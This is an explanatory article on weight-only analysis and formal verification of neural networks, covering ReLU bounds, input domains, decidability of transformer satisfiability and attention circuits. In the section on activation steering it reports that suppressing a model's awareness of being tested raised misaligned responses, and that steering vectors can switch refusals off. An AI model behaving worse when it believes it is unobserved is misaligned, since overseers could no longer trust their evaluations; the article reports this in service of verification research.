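# What a neural network's weights alone can certify about its behaviour on every input

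## What it means for weights to settle behaviour on every input

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another using many stored constants, called parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit some body of data. Most of what is known about trained networks comes from running them on inputs and recording their outputs or internal values. Weight-only analysis means reasoning about a network from its parameters and its architecture (the fixed plan of how the parameters combine with the input) without running it on sample inputs. The parameters and architecture together determine the output for every possible input, including untried ones, so a correct deduction from them can hold for all inputs at once. Determining which deductions a given network allows is harder, and a network with two neurons is enough to show why.

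### The parts of a network

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a weight matrix $A$, a bias vector $b$ and an activation function $\sigma$. The layer maps a vector $x$ to $\sigma(Ax+b)$, and a network is a chain of layers, each applied to the previous layer's output. The weights are the entries of the matrices. A common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces each entry $z$ of a vector with $\max(z,0)$.

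Leaving biases aside, depth would add nothing to a network without activation functions. Two layers would compute $A_2(A_1x)=(A_2A_1)x$, which is multiplication by a single matrix, and that matrix would determine the network's behaviour on every input.

Language models also need token embeddings and attention. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and each token's embedding is a vector stored as one row of a weight matrix. Attention moves information between positions in the text. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a model small enough to follow. Each position starts as the embedding of its token plus a vector for the position itself. The attention layer computes a score between each position and every position up to and including it, by multiplying their vectors together through a pair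 of weight matrices. Softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one, converts the scores into mixing proportions. The layer mixes the positions' vectors in these proportions, passes the mixture through two more weight matrices, and adds the result to the vector already at the position. A last matrix turns the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the model predicts the token with the highest score. Larger models alternate attention with ordinary layers many times.

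Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication. The exceptions are the softmax, the activation functions, and the places where one quantity that depends on the input multiplies another. These make it difficult to determine the network's behaviour from its weights.

### Two neurons and a tempting formula

Take the network

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

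Its first weight matrix has rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and its second is the single row $(1,-1)$. Multiplying the second by the first gives $(0,2)$. If this product describes the network, then $f=2x_2$ and $x_1$ has no effect.

That is right at $(3,1)$, where the output is $4-2=2$. But the output is 1 at $(0,1)$ and 0 at $(-3,1)$, although $x_2$ is still 1. The matrix product leaves out the ReLUs, which change nothing only when $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ are both at least zero, or equivalently when $x_1\ge|x_2|$. Everywhere else at least one ReLU clips its input, and the formula fails except on the line $x_2=0$, where the network and the formula both give 0.

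So whether "$f=2x_2$" is true depends on the set of inputs it covers. A universal claim is a statement that something holds for every input in a stated set. A full statement of one specifies a domain, which is the set of inputs; a property, which the output should have; and a tolerance, which is how far the output may stray from the property before the claim counts as broken. For example, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, study circuits, which are parts of a network that supposedly perform some task while the rest is held at fixed values. They require the circuit's output to differ from the whole network's by at most $\delta$ for every input in a union of small balls around chosen examples. The balls are the domain, agreement is the property and $\delta$ is the tolerance. A certificate is a proof, often computer-generated, that a universal claim holds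 on its whole domain.

For the two-neuron network, "$f=2x_2$ wherever $x_1\ge|x_2|$, with tolerance zero" is a true universal claim. There is also a weaker statement with no restriction on the inputs at all. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, and it never grows faster than its input does. Hence for any two numbers $a\ge b$,

$$0\le \mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(b)\le a-b.$$

Let $a=x_1+x_2$ and $b=x_1-x_2$, so that $a-b=2x_2$. If $x_2$ is positive, then $0\le f\le 2x_2$. If $x_2$ is negative, $a$ and $b$ swap roles and $2x_2\le f\le 0$. So $f$ lies between 0 and $2x_2$ on every input. No bound that uses $x_2$ alone can be tighter, because for any fixed $x_2$, $f$ equals $2x_2$ when $x_1$ is large and positive, and 0 when $x_1$ is large and negative. $x_1$ therefore determines where in the interval the output falls, although it has no effect in the matrix product.

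The bound also gives the tolerance that the original formula needs. Let the domain be the square where both inputs lie between $-1$ and 1. At $(-1,1)$ the network gives 0 and the formula gives 2, so the tolerance has to be at least 2, and the bound shows that 2 is enough. This is poor, since the formula "$f=0$" achieves the same tolerance on the same square. The formula "$f=x_2$", the midpoint of the bound, does better, with a worst error of 1. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) brackets the errors of much larger systems in the same way. An attack finds a bad input, which gives a lower limit on the worst error, and a proof gives an upper limit. For those systems the two limits usually differ, and the true worst error lies between them.

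### The same weights with a different activation

Now keep every weight and replace ReLU with squaring:

$$g(x_1,x_2)=(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2=4x_1x_2.$$

The squares of $x_1$ and $x_2$ cancel and the cross terms add. The derivation puts no condition on the inputs, so the formula holds for every pair of real numbers. It is a closed form, meaning an explicit formula for the output in terms of the weights and the input that is valid on every input.

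| Input | ReLU network | $2x_2$ | Squaring network | $4x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,1)$ | 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $(-3,1)$ | 0 | 2 | −12 | −12 |

Two networks with identical weights but different activation functions therefore allow different conclusions about behaviour. With squaring, algebra on the weights gives an identity that holds on every input, whereas with ReLU the same algebra gives a formula for one region, and the only statement that holds on every input is a bound. Squaring is a special case of the bilinear layers that Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trace the difference to the usual elementwise nonlinearities, which obscure how weights, inputs and outputs relate.

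A ReLU network can have an exact formula, given in pieces. Each of the two ReLUs in $f$ is either on or off, which makes four cases, and $f$ is linear in each. But $n$ neurons allow up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, so for larger networks people mostly settle for relaxation methods, which give bounds by enclosing each ReLU between simpler functions.

For another thing, some particular ReLU networks do compute something simple everywhere. Bollig's example is

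$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2),$$

which equals $\max(x_1,x_2)$ for all real inputs. The last two terms always add up to $x_2$, and $\max(x_1-x_2,0)+x_2$ is the maximum. Multiplying this network's weight matrices gives $x_1+x_2$, which at $(3,2)$ is 5 instead of 3. So the identity is real, but it comes from an argument about these particular weights, and the general recipe of multiplying matrices misses it.

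### Four kinds of result

Weight-based claims about a network's behaviour come in four strengths, and papers do not always make clear which strength they are claiming.

**An exact identity** gives the output itself, with tolerance zero. For example, $g=4x_1x_2$ holds on all inputs, and $f=2x_2$ holds on the region where $x_1\ge|x_2|$. In principle, one can derive everything else from an identity.

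**A sound bound** is a limit that no input in the domain violates, however loose it is. "$f$ lies between 0 and $2x_2$" is sound and as tight as a bound in $x_2$ alone can be, while "$f$ lies between −1,000 and 1,000 on the square" is sound but of little use. A sound bound that is too loose to rule anything out, such as "accuracy is at least 0%", is vacuous. Vacuous bounds are a constant problem in this field because soundness is easy to achieve if tightness does not matter.

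**An average over a distribution** describes the inputs collectively. Suppose both inputs of $f$ come uniformly from the square. The formula $f=2x_2$ is then exact with probability 1/4, because the region where it holds covers a quarter of the square (ignoring the line $x_2=0$, which has no area). Its mean error is 1/2, because for a fixed $x_2$ the average of $f$ over $x_1$ is $x_2$, so the formula is off by $|x_2|$ on average, and $|x_2|$ averages 1/2. These figures follow from the weights without sampling, and they are compatible with the worst error of 2. An average can be proved rigorously without settling the output on any individual input. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and their proofs give lower bounds on accuracy over all such sequences. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8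 million, possible sequences, so that average still leaves some 13,000 wrong answers, and the accuracy figure does not identify them.

An average does settle individual inputs in one important case. If the average squared difference between two polynomials is zero under a Gaussian distribution, which gives some weight to every region, then the polynomials agree everywhere. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of fact for networks whose outputs are polynomials. It computes a Gaussian average similarity directly from the weights. This similarity equals 1 exactly when the two networks are the same function up to a positive scale factor, but a value such as 0.99 does not guarantee this.

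**A description checked only on samples** is the weakest of the four, and it is easy to mistake for a stronger one when it describes weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, aiming for a split in which only a few pieces matter for any one input. In a demanding test, an adversary picks how much of the supposedly unneeded pieces to remove on each datapoint, and the model's output should stay about the same. The adversary does not choose the inputs, so the test covers only sampled data. The method is therefore not a weight-only analysis, and its findings, which may well be correct, are not claims about every input.

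Ladner and Althoff's experiments on replacement networks show how much a description checked only on samples can change when the input changes slightly. Replacement networks are simpler networks that people train to imitate part of a language model and then read for recognisable concepts, and they are usually evaluated on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff swapped a single word for a synonym and compared the twenty strongest concepts before and after. On a scale where 1 means no change, the overlap in the worst layer ranged from 0.27 to 0.70 across nine pairings of model and replacement. Some of that change comes from the language models, which are fragile too. In a follow-up experiment, GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, changed its next-word prediction for 21% of such swaps. Hadad and colleagues found something similar in vision models, where circuits that had passed a check on samples stopped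 matching the full network under even infinitesimal changes to the input.

### Why test data cannot establish a universal claim

A single counterexample refutes a claim about every input, but passing tests alone cannot prove one on a continuous domain, because infinitely many inputs always remain untested. Bollig gives a second ReLU network with the same shape as the maximum network but untidy weights. It outputs 3.049 at $(3,2)$, 9.026 at $(4,9)$ and 92.79 at $(4,93)$, which suggests that it computes roughly the maximum. More tests on positive inputs would have strengthened that guess, but the weights show that it is wrong. The second layer multiplies ReLU outputs, which are never negative, by positive weights and adds 0.07, so the network's output is never below 0.07, whereas the maximum at $(-10,-10)$ is −10.

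Testing more random inputs can still miss some of a network's behaviour. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) constructs a ReLU network that shows this. One instance of the construction has 4,000 inputs, each 0 or 1. The first 1,000 push the output up, the next 2,000 push it down twice as hard, and the rest do nothing. The network outputs 1 only if the ones in the first block outnumber those in the second by more than two to one. A random input has around 500 ones in the first block and 1,000 in the second, and by the paper's bound the chance that it produces an output of 1 is at most $e^{-125}$, or about 5 in $10^{55}$. A tester drawing random inputs will almost certainly see only zeros in any feasible number of draws. Yet setting the first block to 1 and the second to 0 produces an output of 1, and that input is easy to find from the weights.

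Czumaj and Sohler prove that, for members of this family with proportionally smaller blocks, a procedure that inspects randomly chosen weights will reject the claim "the output is always 0" with high probability. The number of weights it needs does not grow with the network, whereas testing the claim on random inputs would take exponentially many inputs. The procedure can err, so it does not produce certificates, but it shows that a small sample of weights can give evidence of rare behaviour that outputs on random inputs almost never reveal.

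The exception is a finite domain small enough to check completely. Running a network on every input in the domain settles any claim about its outputs there, without any understanding of the weights. Gross and colleagues do this as a baseline for their 16.8 million sequences. They kept the sequences to four tokens because that was the longest length at which checking every sequence was feasible.

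## Choosing the set of inputs the claim covers

Gross and colleagues estimate that running one of their small models on all $64^4$ sequences takes about $2^{47}$, or 140 trillion, arithmetic operations. Each further token multiplies the number of sequences by the vocabulary size, which is 64 for their model and 50,257 for a real language model such as GPT-2. GPT-2's vocabulary gives about 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens and 127 trillion triples. A computer that ran a million sequences per second would need 42 minutes for the pairs, four years for the triples and about 200,000 years for sequences of four, although GPT-2 accepts sequences of up to 1,024 tokens.

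So a claim about every input to a realistic language model needs an argument that handles many inputs at once. Such arguments often work on a larger set than the one of interest, because the larger set is easier to describe. The usual candidates for a domain are:

- all token sequences of one fixed length, which is a finite set;
- all token sequences of any length, which is an infinite set;
- the convex hull of token embeddings, meaning the tokens' vectors together with every weighted average of them;
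- a ball or box around one chosen input, meaning every vector within some distance of it, or every vector whose entries each differ from the input's entries by at most some amount;
- all real vectors of the right size;
- the activations (internal values) that a layer inside the network can receive when the network runs on permitted inputs.

### Proofs carry over to smaller sets, but counterexamples may not

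Let $h(x)$ measure how far the output at $x$ strays from the claimed property. If the set $D$ lies inside a larger set $D'$, then

$$\max_{x\in D}h(x)\le\max_{x\in D'}h(x).$$

A proof that $h$ stays within the tolerance on $D'$ therefore also covers $D$. A counterexample in $D$ disproves the claim on both sets, but a counterexample in $D'$ but outside $D$ does not settle whether the claim holds on $D$.

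The squaring network $g=4x_1x_2$ shows how much the choice of input set can matter. Suppose its two inputs are the coordinates of a single token's embedding, and the only two permitted tokens have the embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The output is 0 for both.

| Domain | Smallest output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|
| The two tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Their convex hull (the segment between them) | 0 | 1 |
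| The smallest box that contains both | 0 | 4 |
| The smallest ball that contains both | −0.5 | 4 |
| All real vectors | no limit | no limit |

The claim "the output is always 0" is true on the tokens and false on every other set in the table. The output is furthest from 0 at the midpoint $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ on the segment and at $(1,1)$ in the box, and neither point is a token. A proof that the output never exceeds 4 on the box also holds for the tokens, but the bound is loose there because the output is always 0.

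Enlarging the domain does not weaken an exact identity. The formula $g=4x_1x_2$ holds on all real vectors, so it holds on every set in the table, and one can then work out the range of $g$ on whichever set is relevant. A bound can become weaker on a larger domain, because it has to allow for the worst point there even if that point never occurs in practice.

### Convex hulls turn a list of sentences into a continuous set

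Take a sentence with ten words, each of which has five acceptable versions (itself and four synonyms). There are $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, versions of the sentence. Ladner and Althoff avoid listing them. For each position $i$ they collect the embeddings $E_i$ of the word and its synonyms, take the convex hull of those vectors, and let every position vary independently over its own hull:

$$\mathcal{X}=\mathrm{conv}(E_1)\times\mathrm{conv}(E_2)\times\cdots\times\mathrm{conv}(E_{10}).$$

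Fifty vectors describe a continuous set that contains all 9.8 million sentences. A verifier, a program that tries to prove a stated property for every input in a continuous set, can use this set as its domain.

The set $\mathcal{X}$ is exactly the convex hull of the 9.8 million sentences, so handling each position separately adds no looseness. A convex function, such as a linear function or the length of a vector, reaches its maximum over a convex hull at a corner. The corners of $\mathcal{X}$ are real sentences, so maximizing such a function over $\mathcal{X}$ gives the same result as checking every sentence. The looseness comes from functions that can rise higher between the corners than at any corner, as $g$ does between its two tokens. Attention is one of these, since it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input.

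Putting a box around the hull adds more inputs. Three synonyms span a flat triangle in GPT-2's 768-dimensional embedding space, whereas the smallest box around them has some width along every coordinate in which they differ. Verifiers often use boxes because intervals are easy to push through a network, but a box discards the relations between coordinates. The same loss occurs inside attention if a verifier keeps only an interval for each attention score. Suppose a layer mixes two positions and each score lies between 0 and 1. The intervals allow scores of 1 and 0, which softmax turns into mixing proportions of 0.73 and 0.27. But if the same part of the input sets both scores, so that they are always equal, the true proportions are one half each.

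Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that the worst case over a box of attention scores lies at a corner of the box. A box for $n$ positions has $2^n$ corners, but after sorting the positions by their coefficients in the quantity to be bounded, the number of corners to check is only proportional to $n$. Their method gives the tightest sound bound possible from score intervals alone, and on small attention models for image classification it certified considerably more inputs than looser treatments of softmax. A tighter bound would need information that the intervals do not contain about how the scores vary together and how a position's score relates to the vector it contributes.

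A synonym hull is also too small for some purposes. It covers word-for-word replacements in one sentence, but a paraphrase that reorders the sentence or changes its length can fall outside. In Ladner and Althoff's experiments, full paraphrases by a language model changed the strongest concepts much more than single synonyms did, and the worst-layer overlap fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. Replacing each synonym list with the whole vocabulary would cover every sequence of that length, but it would make the hull much larger and the bound looser.

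### Vectors that no text produces

A claim that holds for ordinary prompts can fail for arbitrary activations. There are finitely many prompts of bounded length, so they can produce only finitely many vectors at any given layer, while the space of possible vectors is continuous. Activation steering, in which an experimenter adds a chosen vector to a model's activations as it runs, can create activations that no such prompt produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) cites earlier work in which adding one vector was enough to switch a chat model's refusals on or off. It also cites Anthropic's tests of Claude 4.5, in which the model gave almost no unsafe responses to ordinary prompts, but up to 8% misaligned responses in one trial with a steering vector that suppressed its awareness of being tested.

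Mishra and colleagues ask whether any prompt could have produced the steered activations. For a prompt $s$, a steering vector $v$ and another prompt $s'$, they take the squared distance between the steered activation of $s$ and the natural activation of $s'$. This distance is an analytic function of the model's weights, which roughly means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution hits with probability zero. One choice of weights with a nonzero distance rules out the first case. So, for randomly initialised weights and ordinary training, the steered activation almost surely (with probability one) matches no prompt. The argument also covers steering vectors built the usual way, by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average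 on a contrasting set. Even a vector built to force a match at one position will almost surely fail to match at the next.

Researchers looked for matching prompts in three openly available language models and found none. They used an algorithm that tries to recover a prompt from its activations, and they also tried prompts that contain many examples.

This is good evidence that a counterexample among vectors is usually not itself an input, but weaker evidence that no text has the same effect. The theorem concerns only exact equality. Finitely many points have measure zero however densely they fill a region, so the theorem would still hold if some prompt came within a billionth of the steered activation. The model's visible output is a choice of tokens, and many different activations can lead to the same choice. Finding out whether some text has the same effect as a vector counterexample therefore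 takes a separate search.

If two different texts produced the same activation, a layer would treat them as one input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that this almost surely does not happen at the last token of a prompt, which determines the next-word prediction. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, analytic activation functions, random initial weights from a distribution with a density, and a finite number of gradient-descent steps. It uses the same fact about analytic functions, plus an argument that a training step cannot move a spread-out distribution of weights onto a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues also found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six language models.

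"Almost surely" describes randomly drawn weights, though, and a certificate has to concern one particular network. If two tokens had identical embeddings, swapping them would leave the activations unchanged, and the only way to rule that out is to inspect the embedding matrix. The proof also excludes ReLU, which has a corner at zero, and quantization, which rounds numbers to a few bits. Since computers store every number with finite precision, the theorem does not strictly apply to any stored model.

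Still, the result can help anyone who finds a vector counterexample check whether a prompt produces it. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activations at all positions of one layer. The activation at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the algorithm works from left to right, trying each vocabulary token after the prefix it has already recovered and keeping the one whose activation matches. For ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, this takes at most about 500,000 trials, compared with some $10^{47}$ possible sequences. If no token matches at some position, then no prompt produces that sequence of activations, up to rounding error.

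### Proving claims over all token sequences

A claim can also cover token sequences directly instead of vectors. Proving that no permitted sequence makes the network output 1 is as hard as deciding whether such a sequence exists. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies this problem for encoders, which are transformers that read a sequence and classify it without generating text.

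If the length of the sequence is bounded, the search always ends, because one can try every sequence. The problem is NP-complete when the bound counts at its full value, so that a bound of 1,000 adds 1,000 to the size of the problem. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but no known algorithm finds them in time polynomial in the size of the problem. If the bound is written in binary, a short description can permit exponentially long sequences, and the problem becomes complete for NEXPTIME, a class that provably contains problems with no polynomial-time algorithm. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) considers whether any prompt up to a given length makes a model reveal protected text. If the model's output involves no randomness, finding such a prompt is NP-complete and certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete. A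 leaking prompt is itself a short proof that the model leaks, but proofs that no prompt leaks cannot always be short and quick to check unless NP equals co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

These are worst-case results about whole families of networks, and restricting the architecture can remove the difficulty. Consider a model with one attention layer and one attention head (a single set of scores) that chooses between two output tokens. Fix the last token of the prompt. Each position $i$ then contributes a positive weight $b_i$ and a value $v_i$ that depend only on the token at that position, and the difference between the scores of the two output tokens is

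$$f=\beta+\frac{\sum_i b_iv_i}{\sum_i b_i}.$$

Since $\sum_i b_i$ is positive, $f$ has the same sign as

$$\sum_i b_i(\beta+v_i).$$

This is a sum with one term per position, so one can find the worst prompt by choosing the worst token at each position independently. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and prompts of length $N$, there are $V^N$ prompts, but the check takes only about $V^2N$ steps, including the repetition for each possible last token. Feng and Stiller extend the idea to models whose earlier layers each look only at a short window of neighbouring tokens. The method requires exact fractions in the final average. With two heads in one layer, exact certification is co-NP-complete because the two denominators no longer cancel together, though the hard cases may need extremely small differences between the output scores. Certifying two successive layers of full attention, with one head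 each, is hard even without such small differences.

Without a length bound, the problem can become undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every network. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show this for encoders that attend only to the highest-scoring positions (hardmax) and whose position vectors contain running sums. They encode proposed solutions to a tiling puzzle as token sequences and construct a network that accepts a sequence exactly when the tiles fit. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a puzzle has a solution, so none can decide whether such a network accepts any input. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits of precision grows only with the logarithm of the length.

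They left open whether softmax has the same problem. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that it does, with two attention layers, no position information and every position able to see every other. Attention with equal scores computes an average, so one layer can give each position the fraction of tokens that are "a". A ReLU step can then set that number to zero everywhere except at positions that hold "b", and a second averaging layer gives the number of a's times the number of b's, divided by the squared length. A network can therefore test polynomial equations in the token counts. Deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers is Hilbert's tenth problem, and Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

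Real computers use a fixed number of bits per number, which makes the problem decidable again. For encoders with softmax or hardmax, fixed-width arithmetic and a repeating position pattern, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that if the network accepts any sequence, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the network's size. This is because fixed-width numbers can represent only a limited number of states, so one can cut pieces out of a longer accepted sequence and the network will still accept it. The search is therefore finite, but it may still be impractically long, and with arbitrary position vectors they prove the problem NEXPTIME-hard. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) reports similar complexity results for state-space models, a different architecture for sequences, under a bounded context or fixed-width arithmetic.

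Other idealisations lead to worse bounds. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) analyses transformers in which each position copies from the single highest-scoring position and breaks ties by taking the leftmost or rightmost. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts anything is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same sequences. Such problems are generally expected to take doubly exponential time. The shortest accepted sequence can have length $2^{2^n}$ for a network whose size is polynomial in $n$. At $n=5$ that is over four billion tokens, so running such a network on every sequence of ordinary length could miss the only inputs it accepts. The construction relies on attention to the nearest earlier match, which lets a small network check a huge counter written out in its input.

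Bollig describes general positive decidability results for transformers as unexplored, and the decidable cases above all depend on a length bound, limited precision or a special form of attention. But undecidability only rules out a method that works for every network, so a particular network can still have a proof. Bollig also describes a two-layer encoder that accepts exactly the well-formed strings of brackets, of any length. One component checks that no prefix has more closing than opening brackets, and another checks that the totals are equal. The proof is short because someone designed the weights with it in mind.

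If a model generates text before it answers, the domain must also limit the length of that text. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) shows that softmax transformers that write out intermediate steps can carry out any computation, given a suitable encoding of relative positions. Without a limit on those steps, no algorithm can decide in general whether a model will ever reach a particular answer, even for a single prompt.

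### Text models, image models and inner layers

For a text model, the relevant set is usually the token sequences up to the context length, with a stated vocabulary and a stated limit on the output. Enumeration is the best choice for one or two free tokens, perhaps inside a longer fixed prompt. For more free tokens, a practical approach is to try a proof over the product of hulls, one length at a time, and to test any counterexample against real tokens. A ball around one sentence's embedding is a poor substitute, although it matches the standard robustness question, which *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) defines as whether a property holds for every permitted perturbation of one given input. If the ball is too small to reach another token's embedding, a proof covers no text except the original sentence.

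The same question suits image models much better. An image is a vector of pixel brightnesses, and any vector with entries between 0 and 1 becomes an image when rounded to the usual 256 levels. Rounding moves each pixel by at most about 0.002, so a counterexample is nearly always close to a real file, and running the network on the rounded version shows whether it is still a counterexample. Covering the box of all possible images would be more ambitious, but most of the box is noise with no correct label, so nobody can write down the property "the classification is right" there. In a small ball around a labelled photograph, it is reasonable to require the label to stay the same. Hadad and colleagues use a union of such balls, which does not cover images far from all the chosen ones. The whole box does work for properties that need no labels, such as agreement between two networks.

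For an inner layer, the ideal domain is the set of activations the network produces as its input ranges over the permitted set, which Hadad and colleagues call the reachable activation space. This set can rarely be described exactly. Starting from the input set and enclosing the effect of each layer in turn gives a set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable activation, but Ladner and Althoff find that these enclosures often become too loose to be useful. They instead run the model on perturbed sentences and take the convex hull of the activations they observe. Their faithfulness bounds for GPT-2 are proven over that hull, but the hull is not guaranteed to contain every activation that other permitted sentences would produce. The proof does not cover sentences whose activations fall outside it.

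One proposal is to close the gap block by block, by proving that any input in one block's input box produces an output inside the next block's input box. Chaining these proofs would cover the whole model from the first embedding onwards. So far the boxes are too small for this. For one replacement network at layer 6 of GPT-2, the box is too small by a factor of about five.

Many language models offer another option, because they normalise each position's vector before a layer reads it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's $d$ entries and divides by $\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x)+\varepsilon}$, where $\mathrm{var}(x)$ is the variance of the entries and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. The result $y$ satisfies

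$$\|y\|^2=\frac{d\,\mathrm{var}(x)}{\mathrm{var}(x)+\varepsilon}\le d,$$

so it always lies in a ball of radius $\sqrt d$, or about 27.7 for GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A learned scale and shift then stretch and move the ball in a way that one can read from the weights. The resulting set contains everything the layer can receive from any text of any length, with no sampling and no need to analyse earlier layers. It also contains a great many vectors that no text produces, so bounds over it can be loose, and a counterexample inside it needs the same checking as any other vector.

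## Writing one layer's output as a formula in its weights

A network without activation functions is the easiest to write as a formula, because its weight matrices multiply into a single matrix $M$ and its output is $Mx$. Raising input $j$ by one raises output $i$ by $M_{ij}$, whatever the other inputs are, so input $j$ has no effect on output $i$ if and only if $M_{ij}=0$.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) starts with a transformer that has no layers. An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns the current token into a vector, and an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns that vector into a score for each possible next token. The product $W_UW_E$ is a table of these scores, with a column for each current token and a row for each next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has 2.5 billion entries. Earlier tokens have no effect, so the column for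 "Barack" gives the model's prediction for every prompt ending in that token. Training pushes the table towards the logarithm of how often each token follows each other token, but the table describes the model exactly whether or not training succeeded.

### Three tables for one layer of attention

Elhage and colleagues then add one attention layer. They leave out biases and layer normalisation, and the formula below leaves out positions too. Suppose the prompt is $t_1,\dots,t_n$ and its last token is $b=t_n$. A single attention head, with query, key, value and output matrices $W_Q,W_K,W_V,W_O$, adds a mixture of the tokens' vectors to the vector already at the last position. Multiplying by $W_U$ and expanding the sum gives the score of each candidate next token $c$:

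$$D_{c,b}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,C_{c,t_i},\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{S_{b,t_i}}}{\sum_{j}e^{S_{b,t_j}}}.$$

The three tables in this formula are products of weight matrices:

- $D=W_UW_E$ is the direct path, which is the table of the model with no layers;
- $S=W_E^TW_Q^TW_KW_E$ is the query-key (QK) circuit, which sets how much the last token draws on each earlier token;
- $C=W_UW_OW_VW_E$ is the output-value (OV) circuit, which sets how a token affects the next-token scores once the head draws on it.

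Each table has one row and one column per vocabulary token, and anyone with the weights can compute all three before seeing a prompt. If the layer has several heads, each head has its own $S$ and $C$, and the heads' contributions add up. The exact check for one-head models described above uses quantities from these tables. In that check, $b_i$ is $e^{S_{b,t_i}}$, $v_i$ is a difference between two rows of $C$, and $\beta$ is a difference between two rows of $D$.

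Gross and colleagues do the same expansion with positions included, for their transformers that output the largest of four numbers. Position vectors add one 64 by 4 table to the scores and another to the copied output. The full formula also has three 64 by 64 tables, so 12,800 numbers determine the output on all 16.8 million sequences.

In the trained models, the attention score hardly depends on the last token, and it rises by about 1.24 on average each time the source number goes up by one. Since $e^{1.24}$ is about 3.4, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. In the OV table, the diagonal entry is the largest in its row for all numbers above roughly 7, so the head mostly raises the score of whichever number it attends to. The position tables and the direct path contribute little. Setting the position part of the attention scores to zero changed average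 accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%.

For ordinary language models, Elhage and colleagues read $S$ and $C$ together as a list of skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier token A and the current token B raise the score of C. Most of the large entries they found involve copying, where an earlier token raises the chance of the same token appearing later. The tables also predict specific mistakes. Suppose one head raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The OV table has one entry for the effect of "keep" on "mind" and one for its effect on "bay", and neither depends on the current token, so the same head must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the tables.

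It is harder to summarise a table with billions of entries. Elhage and colleagues tried counting a head as a copying head when the eigenvalues of its OV table are mostly positive, and 10 of the 12 heads in one model qualified. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. But positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies every token, as they point out. For two tokens, the table

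$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&-4\\2&5\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 3, yet the first token lowers its own score by 1. The entries of the table are exact, whereas "this is a copying head" is a summary that can be wrong for individual tokens.

### Where softmax mixes the tables

The attention proportions $a_i$ depend on the whole prompt, because softmax divides each token's weight by the total over all the tokens. In Gross and colleagues' models, with the average score step of 1.24, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention in the sequence 50, 49, 0, 0 but only about 53% in 50, 49, 49, 49. The 50 therefore contributes less in the second sequence, even though its entries are the same in both.

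A one-layer attention model is not, in general, a sum of skip-trigrams. For example, consider a task where each prompt is a colour (red or blue), an animal (cat or dog) and a fixed last token, and the correct answer is "yes" for red cat and blue dog and "no" for red dog and blue cat. In a sum of skip-trigrams, the colour and the animal would each add a separate amount to the "yes" score minus the "no" score. Adding up this difference for red cat and blue dog would then give the same total as for red dog and blue cat, because each pair of prompts contains each colour and each animal once. The task requires the first total to be positive and the second negative, so no sum of skip-trigrams can do it.

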